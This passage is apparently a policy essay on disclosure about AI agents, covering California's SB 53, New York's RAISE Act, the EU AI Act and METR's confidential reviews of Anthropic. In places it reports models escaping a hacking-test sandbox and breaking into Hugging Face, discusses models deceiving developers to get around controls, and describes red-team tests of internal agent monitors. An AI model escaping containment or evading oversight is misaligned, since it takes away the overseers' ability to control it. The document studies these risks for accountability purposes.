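The record would help much less with a change in wording. A changed hash would not show whether the vendor had corrected a typing error or told the orchestrator to keep going until it had finished the job, as OpenAI does in the Codex prompt. The record also doesn't give the probability that the assistant will obey a planted instruction, which varied widely between scaffolds running the same model in the *HarnessRisk* tests. Dutta and Moharir likewise distinguish a record of an agent's configuration from a test of its behaviour. The ChatGPT agent card is stronger on behaviour and weaker on configuration, so a buyer would want both the card and the record for the same version of the product.

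The distributor could check some entries itself, for example by asking the assistant to attach a harmless file from the finance folder and seeing whether the message goes out. But a refusal would not confirm that the rule was in code, as the vendor had declared. Someone outside the vendor would have to read the code to confirm that.

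## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the EU, and what they let firms withhold

AgentRiskBOM and the other records proposed for agents are voluntary. California and the European Union already require some disclosure, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The American laws mostly cover what the largest developers tell the public, and the EU's rules on architecture cover what a company must be ready to show a regulator.

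### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026 (text reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, who, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

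A large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, because a model helped make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it protects unreleased model weights.

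When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can include all of this in a system card.

Other information goes only to the state. Normally every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models inside the company. All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days. The public cannot obtain either type of report through a records request.

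### Redacting a passage and never writing it

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. These grounds clearly cover keeping information from attackers and rivals. None specifically covers slowing the spread of know-how that speeds up AI development, although a company could probably claim that know-how as a trade secret.

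SB 53 requires a developer to describe the character of any redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. For example, the developer could write that it had removed a classifier's threshold because attackers could use the number to avoid detection. Readers would then know that a threshold exists and could judge the reason for withholding it. The law doesn't specify how much detail a justification needs, so a company might try offering only "security and competitive concerns".

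SB 53 also doesn't give any official the right to read the full version on request. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let the state's Attorney General request unredacted copies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An Attorney General who sued under SB 53 could presumably get the full text during the lawsuit, since the five-year rule requires the company to keep it. But the Attorney General would first need some other reason to suspect the company.

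A larger gap is that the duty to justify redactions applies only to text a company has written and then removed. A developer that never describes its subagents, because no law requires it to, has no redactions to justify. A system card that left out subagents and routing, as OpenAI's did for ChatGPT Agent, would satisfy SB 53 today.

### A law about models

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". An agent's scaffold, tools and router are that other software. A scaffold does not meet the law's definition of a frontier model, which must have been trained with 10²⁶ operations, because components such as permission rules are not trained. This is true even if a scaffold counts as an AI model, which the law defines broadly as "an engineered or machine-based system".

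Parts of the scaffold can still appear indirectly in the published documents. If a company relies on a classifier or a fallback to prevent a catastrophe, its framework and risk summaries should mention it, as OpenAI's system card mentioned the rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex requests. A framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company will evade the systems that oversee it, which are usually part of a scaffold.

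Ordinary agent failures, such as an office assistant sending a customer list to a thief, fall far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths. Anthropic could rewrite Claude Code's whole permission system without having to disclose it publicly under SB 53, unless the change affected how it manages a catastrophic risk or substantially modified the model. Each large developer's framework must describe how the company decides when a modification is substantial enough for a new report, so the company largely sets its own test. A report on the model alone would miss the large differences in safety that the *HarnessRisk* tests found between scaffolds.

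Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it did not consider "whether an AI system is deployed in high-risk environments". SB 53 is a much lighter law, but it does not consider this either.

SB 53 also mostly doesn't cover the software around models, which was the weak point in a July 2026 incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their safety filters off, in an environment cut off from the open internet. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a flaw in an internal service for fetching software packages, escaped through it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

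According to KQED, OpenAI did not have to report the attack to the state, because the law covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of this kind. That is probably right, but the text is less clear than KQED suggests. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is injured. It exempts tests "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway, days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Even a compulsory report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, which has to publish only anonymised yearly totals, starting in 2027.

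### How New York differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 replaced much of it with California's wording, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the two states' laws permit redaction on the same grounds and have the same five-year rule. They also define an AI model the same way, so New York's law, like California's, does not cover the scaffold.

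A small difference in wording could make New York's disclosure law stricter than California's. In California, a framework must describe how a company "approaches" each topic. In New York, it must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one, according to the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). A sentence such as "we monitor our models for signs of deception" might be enough for California, while New York could require the company to explain what the monitor checks and what happens when it raises an alarm. Companies will probably write one framework for both states, in which case Californians would also benefit from the stricter wording.

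New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines in New York can reach $3 million for repeat violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), whereas California's maximum is $1 million even for repeat violations. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in New York, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires it to renew the statement every two years.

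California also gives confidential reports more protection than New York does when officials share them with other agencies. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, whereas according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York's officials may choose whether to consider them.

The New York State Department of Financial Services can also make rules under the RAISE Act, and MultiState notes that the department may consider further reporting or publication requirements. It might use this power to find out more about the software around a model, but it would have to base any such rule on a law written about models. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

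### The threat of a federal override

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws, among others.

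An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That would take an Act of Congress or a court ruling, and neither had overturned SB 53 by mid-November 2026, when Moses listed it among California's current laws. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York was by then registering developers and that its Attorney General had just announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act.

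### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Because SB 53 makes frameworks binding, outsiders can read one and accuse the company of breaking it. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of this within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with a high cybersecurity risk, to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk, but the Midas Project said the company appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

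OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex included this clarification. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

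Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty or finding from the complaint has become public, so it is still unclear how strictly the state will hold companies to their frameworks.

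On the Midas Project's reading of OpenAI's promise, outsiders could largely check whether the company had kept it. They needed to know only the risk category and which safeguards OpenAI had used. OpenAI had announced the category itself, and the system card was good evidence of the safeguards. On OpenAI's reading, outsiders also needed to know how autonomous the model was. The evidence for that came from OpenAI's own tests and advisers, so outsiders had to take it on trust that the company had kept its promise.

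The ambiguity might not help OpenAI much in court. SB 53 excuses a false statement about risk if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but has no exception like this for failing to follow a framework. A judge could still accept OpenAI's interpretation. If the system card had materially changed the rule instead of clarifying it, OpenAI would have had 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification.

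Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, complained that the law requires little, since a company chooses its own safety plan and then only has to follow it and be honest about it. This also rewards vague plans, because it is harder to show that a company broke a promise to use "appropriate safeguards" than a promise to run a particular monitor. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the main choices California has to make. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so bad publicity may put more pressure on companies.

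### The EU's two descriptions of "system architecture"

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the only one of the three laws that explicitly requires a description of architecture, and it does so in two places.

Annex IV applies to high-risk systems, which include AI used for recruitment, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. The provider, usually the company that sells the system, must document "how software components build on or feed into each other" and fit into the overall processing. This wording covers an agent's orchestrator, router and subagents. The provider must also describe the system's general logic, its main design choices, any models or tools from other companies, and its cybersecurity measures. Annex IV does not mention system prompts, but if an agent's permission rules exist only in a prompt, the provider can hardly explain the agent's logic without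 describing those rules.

Annex XI uses almost the same words for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Here the duty applies to the model's developer, and only "where applicable".

It isn't obvious what the system architecture of a model is, because the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary commitments from July 2025 that developers can use to show compliance, interprets the duty more usefully. Signatories agree to document how their model fits into AI systems, so far as they know. Anthropic knows how Claude Code works, so on this reading it should have a description of that scaffold ready for the regulator. It usually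 wouldn't know how a customer has arranged the subagents in an office assistant.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but that chapter contains this commitment.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Under that proposal, the rules for uses such as recruitment would apply by December 2027 at the latest.

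### Who can read the EU documents

Neither description goes to the public. The provider of a high-risk system shows its documentation to national authorities on request and, for some products, to an independent body that checks the product before sale. The authorities can also demand source code, but only if they need it to judge compliance and have exhausted the documents and ordinary tests. The developer of a model shows its documentation on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

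Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary information, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules should largely satisfy a company that worries about rivals. Someone could still break into the regulator's computers, although the deletion requirement reduces how much they could steal.

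Signatories to the Code agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. Unlike SB 53, the Code doesn't require them to describe or justify these removals in the published version, so a reader may not realise that a passage is missing. But the AI Office receives a much fuller version and can judge whether the removals were reasonable, a check that California lacks.

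### The office assistant under each law

Suppose a small software vendor built the chemical distributor's office assistant on a model rented from a large laboratory. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the laboratory to publish its framework and a report on the model. Neither law requires the vendor to publish anything, because it has not trained a frontier model.

This would probably remain true if the vendor trained the model further. SB 53 counts both the original training and later changes towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but a frontier developer must have used that much computing power itself. A vendor that used 10²² operations would have reached one ten-thousandth of the threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups that SB 53 did not properly account for such downstream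 developers. The groups mainly wanted to protect laboratories from responsibility for other companies' changes, but the same gap leaves customers without information about the agent they are buying.

In the EU, the vendor would be the provider of an AI system. An assistant that looks up orders and drafts emails is not normally high-risk, so Annex IV would not apply. It would apply if the vendor sold the assistant for ranking job applicants.

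| Part of the assistant | California and New York | EU, ordinary office use | EU, sold for ranking job applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rented model | The laboratory publishes a framework and a report | The laboratory documents it for regulators and informs the vendor | The vendor must also explain how it uses the model |
| Scaffold and subagents | No duty | No architecture duty for the vendor | The vendor documents how they feed into each other |
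| The vendor's router | No duty | No architecture duty for the vendor | The vendor documents it as part of the architecture |
| The laboratory's fallback model | The laboratory should mention it if it guards against catastrophic risk | The laboratory should document it for the AI Office as a safeguard | The vendor should include it if it knows about it |
| The vendor's system prompts | No duty | No duty | Not listed by name, but relevant to the system's logic |

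The vendor depends on the laboratory for the information in one of these entries. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. Automatic fallback seems to be such a limit, but the Act's minimum list doesn't name it, and the duty to share information is subject to trade secret protection.

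If the vendor sold the product for ordinary office work and the distributor began using it to rank applicants, the distributor would legally become the provider and have to produce the documentation. The distributor can't see how the vendor's subagents are connected, but the vendor would have to help unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

None of these laws would give the distributor the record it needs before connecting its mail server. For ordinary office use, it would have to get the diagram of subagents and the approval rules through its contract.

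### Industry's security objections

The three trade groups also objected to SB 53 because they feared that criminals or foreign governments would steal the confidential risk summaries from the Office of Emergency Services. They wrote that without "ironclad safeguards", the law could "unintentionally make us less safe".

SB 53 limits what such a thief would find, because developers send summaries rather than their full assessments. The office must also restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, but how well it does this can't be judged from the law's text. The risk grows as more states collect reports, and a similar Illinois law starts in 2027. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A shared system would be easier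 to defend than several improvised ones, but a break-in could expose more.

The trade groups also objected to making companies justify their redactions. They argued that it would be better to exempt trade secrets and security information from disclosure. A justification may tell an attacker which safeguard a company most wants to hide. SB 53 allows for this by requiring companies to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for secrecy permits. Under the trade groups' alternative, readers could not tell a missing safeguard from a secret one, which is also the problem with blank fields in the AI Agent Index.

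The groups supported their case by quoting the expert panel that Newsom had appointed after his veto. But the panel had written that companies can publish "general details about risks" without undermining security, and that they should disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, after warning those who can fix them. Software researchers make the same distinction between publishing a design and publishing an unpatched flaw. The distinction supports withholding a working attack, but it is a poor argument against sending a summary to one state office without publishing it.

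Industry was also divided. Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote that it would formalise what many frontier companies already did. If publishing frameworks and system cards had helped attackers much, those companies would have had reason to stop while publication was still voluntary.

The legislature made concessions before it passed the bill. It moved the assessments of internal use from public reports to confidential summaries, which addressed the security concern. It also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including outside testers. Security is a weak justification for the last two changes, because auditors can work under confidentiality agreements and contractors can report dangers to the Attorney General without telling the public.

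Cost is a better argument against audits and monitoring. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California to extend it by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, the chief executive of AI Squared, warned that such rules would burden smaller developers and protect established ones, though he thought the rules might still be necessary.

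California has since moved towards outside checks. One new law creates state-approved organisations that can verify AI systems, and another requires AI auditors to register from 2029, but Moses notes that neither requires developers to be audited. On 18 November 2026 the state released recommendations for compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations would still need legislation, and a bill passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to treat it as urgent.

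## METR's confidential access to Anthropic's records

California's recommendations are not yet law, so outside evaluators generally need a developer's permission to read its private records. In August 2026, Anthropic gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, access to investigate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, without most of the evidence it had found most informative, which Anthropic had removed.

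In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic presents this kind of confidential access as a compromise between publication and secrecy. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore read the private material and give the public their evidence and conclusions.

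### What METR examined

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews.

The Anthropic data METR saw included measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used for each kind of training, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this list from METR, which called the access unprecedented, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

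Agent architecture is not on the list. The closest item is the analysis of AI speed-up, since Anthropic's staff presumably get much of theirs from agents such as Claude Code. METR's summary of the redactions doesn't mention scaffolds, prompts or subagents either. The case is therefore good evidence on how confidential access works, but it bears only indirectly on whether a developer should hide its orchestrator.

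### The estimate of faster progress

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. It compared growth since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. These are the results, as Bot Mutiny gives them:

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
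| The same data with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the speed has doubled, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, so without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old speed.

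The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can easily tell whether the model succeeded. Even for those, the public numbers are consistent with anything from a slight speed-up to almost a tripling. To narrow that range, readers have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic removed.

### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR quotes Anthropic's description of the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

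That wording fits both the worry about spreading know-how and ordinary commercial rivalry, since the other developers are Anthropic's competitors, but it has little to do with attackers. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its conclusion that it had seen no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. A rival would want the full analysis because it might help the company decide where to invest. Legislators deciding how urgently to act would want it just as much, because the conclusion concerns whether progress will accelerate further.

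METR's report includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where something is missing. The blank fields in the AI Agent Index don't show this. METR warns, though, that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. This may be right, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. The hidden evidence may therefore not all support the same conclusion. It is also hard to guess how Anthropic's interests might have shaped the redactions. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the company was preparing to sell shares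 to the public, and fast progress might please investors but alarm regulators.

Companies redacted much less from earlier reviews. METR assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from cases noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. Anthropic had even more power over a review published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed publication or cut any part, but made no redactions.

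That October review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the November team spent eleven weeks with the company's data and staff. The difference suggests that an evaluator who sees more confidential material can reach better conclusions but can publish a smaller share of the reasons for them.

### Correcting the August risk report

METR's access revealed something the public did not know. Anthropic had published a risk report on its models in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarised the report as saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the company's new production code and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

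METR also read the private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the same document to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought that describing this as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

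The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. Anthropic could also point out that it had suspected its estimate was too high. But it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain it was, and no outsider could have noticed these omissions from the public version.

The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The filing shows that METR's concern was reasonable,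 but not that METR caused the change.

The correction took almost twelve weeks. Readers in August had only Anthropic's version, and anyone who based a decision on it had to do so without METR's.

METR (2026) had already judged in May that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that the survey of how staff used the models had too small a sample and questions too coarse to reveal much about overall risk. An evaluator can publish that sort of criticism without revealing any secrets, because it concerns the reasoning.

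When reviewing a company's report, METR has not always assessed whether the company was right to keep information secret. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the February report relied heavily on non-public evidence and that METR did not review whether leaving this out was appropriate. METR did examine the redactions for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), after reading the unredacted text. Customers therefore still need to check whether a METR review of a document covered what was left out.

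### Access to unreleased models and agent monitors

In its proposal of 14 October 2026 for assessing unreleased models, METR asks for transcripts, checkpoints and computing access. A transcript is a record of what a model read, wrote and did during a task. An agent's complete transcript would include the system prompt, tool results and messages between subagents, so an evaluator could learn much of the agent's architecture from it. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. An evaluator could compare checkpoints to find out when an unwanted behavior appeared and whether later training removed it or only made it harder to see. Computing access would let evaluators run such tests themselves instead of reading about the developer's tests.

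Losing this material would be much more dangerous than losing a risk report. Someone who stole a checkpoint could run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. Stolen transcripts could show which attacks on an agent had worked.

METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, other attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it called both near-misses and increased its spending on security.

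METR also limits what its own staff know, using six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the damage that a careless or dishonest employee could do.

A developer can lower the risk further by keeping the material on its own machines, which leaves fewer copies to steal. Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But this makes the evaluators depend on Anthropic's equipment, and Anthropic may be able to see which files they open.

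The best evidence that access can improve an agent's defences comes from two shorter projects listed in METR's *Updates*. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR published the results of a similar three-week test at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, which also found new vulnerabilities. The developers' own staff had apparently missed these flaws, and the developers could learn of them without first publishing the designs of their safeguards, as in coordinated disclosure of software flaws.

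### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also learn from conversations with staff, and a dispute at OpenAI was about what staff may tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) covers both sides' accounts.

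OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

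The two accounts overlap, because someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still reveal more than the company has agreed to share. To tell whether that happened, an outsider would need OpenAI's rules for dealing with METR and the messages the researchers sent.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make confidential access less useful. A company chooses which documents to hand over, and an evaluator often learns what is missing by talking to the people who do the work. If employees think they could be fired for a frank answer, they will give the prepared one. A company does need some limits on what employees share, since they might otherwise pass on customers' data. It could write those limits down before an assessment begins and promise not to punish anyone who stays within them. Outside evaluators also need whistleblower protection, which SB 53 does not give them.

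### Who chooses the evaluator and approves the redactions

Anthropic chose METR and is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It is in early talks with Hugging Face and other organisations. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

METR meets the financial part of this test fairly well. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A company that pays its auditor can threaten to hire another one, but Anthropic pays METR no fee that it could withhold. It can still withdraw access, which METR needs for this kind of work.

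Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR as a whole would probably have to step aside if its staff had to meet the independence rules for financial auditors. Gyges wrote this in September, before METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the August report. That disagreement counts against the idea that social ties would keep METR quiet, but it doesn't answer Gyges's other complaint, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

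METR's terms have improved, but Anthropic still has the final say over what stays secret. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report on the access Anthropic announced on 15 October, states that the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analyses. Anthropic can still require redactions. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can tell the public that important evidence is missing and hope that the embarrassment leads Anthropic to reverse its decision.

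An appeal would need a third party who could read the disputed passage. One candidate inside Anthropic is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose outside trustees help choose the company's board. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report. Mowshowitz also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full METR report. Trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse either a regulator or a congressional committee, but committees leak. Giving a single official the power to read and restore redacted passages would be less risky. The EU's AI Office could judge such disputes for the companies that report to it.

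### Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside every laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier company give a team such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. He compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

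In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined a law that would place evaluators inside frontier laboratories. It would also require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

A law could answer Gyges's objection about revocable authority if it stopped companies from ending an evaluator's access at will. Evaluators would then be more like bank supervisors, whose power comes from the state rather than the bank. Such a law would not by itself settle who appoints evaluators or who approves redactions, and a legal right of access would be worth much less if a laboratory could still choose a friendly evaluator and cut the findings.

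Gyges's objection about staffing would also remain. Covering five laboratories all year at the November assessment's staffing level would take twelve or thirteen people, but that team studied essentially one question at one company. Checking safeguards, incidents and training as well would take many more people, and few outside the laboratories have the necessary experience.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". The phrase usually means that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules its smaller competitors can't afford. Hosting evaluators would cost a new laboratory proportionally more than it costs Anthropic. A law could reduce this problem by applying only above a revenue threshold, as most of SB 53's duties do. The risk of capture is greater if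 the companies also help decide who qualifies as an evaluator.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises a more basic objection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because the science of losing control of AI is so young. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could mark true or false. Accountants can audit private books because they have already agreed, in public, on how to keep them. AI evaluators are still working out their methods, and other researchers can't correct a method if they never see the evidence it was used on. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face similarly told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according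 to EconoTimes.

This objection is much stronger for a forecast of AI progress than for an agent's permission rules. An evaluator can check whether the office assistant's ban on finance attachments is in code, and a second evaluator should get the same answer. Deciding whether Anthropic's research is about to speed up again takes judgement, so two equally careful teams could disagree after reading the same records.

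The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes the opposite extreme from confidential access in its plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the plan's central idea that everyone can see anything one AI researcher can see, including training code and architecture designs. Publishing know-how would be less dangerous under such an agreement, because governments could ban a method that worried them before a rival used it. Without such an agreement, Anthropic's concern about accelerating other developers is harder to dismiss, and any publication would have to be more selective.
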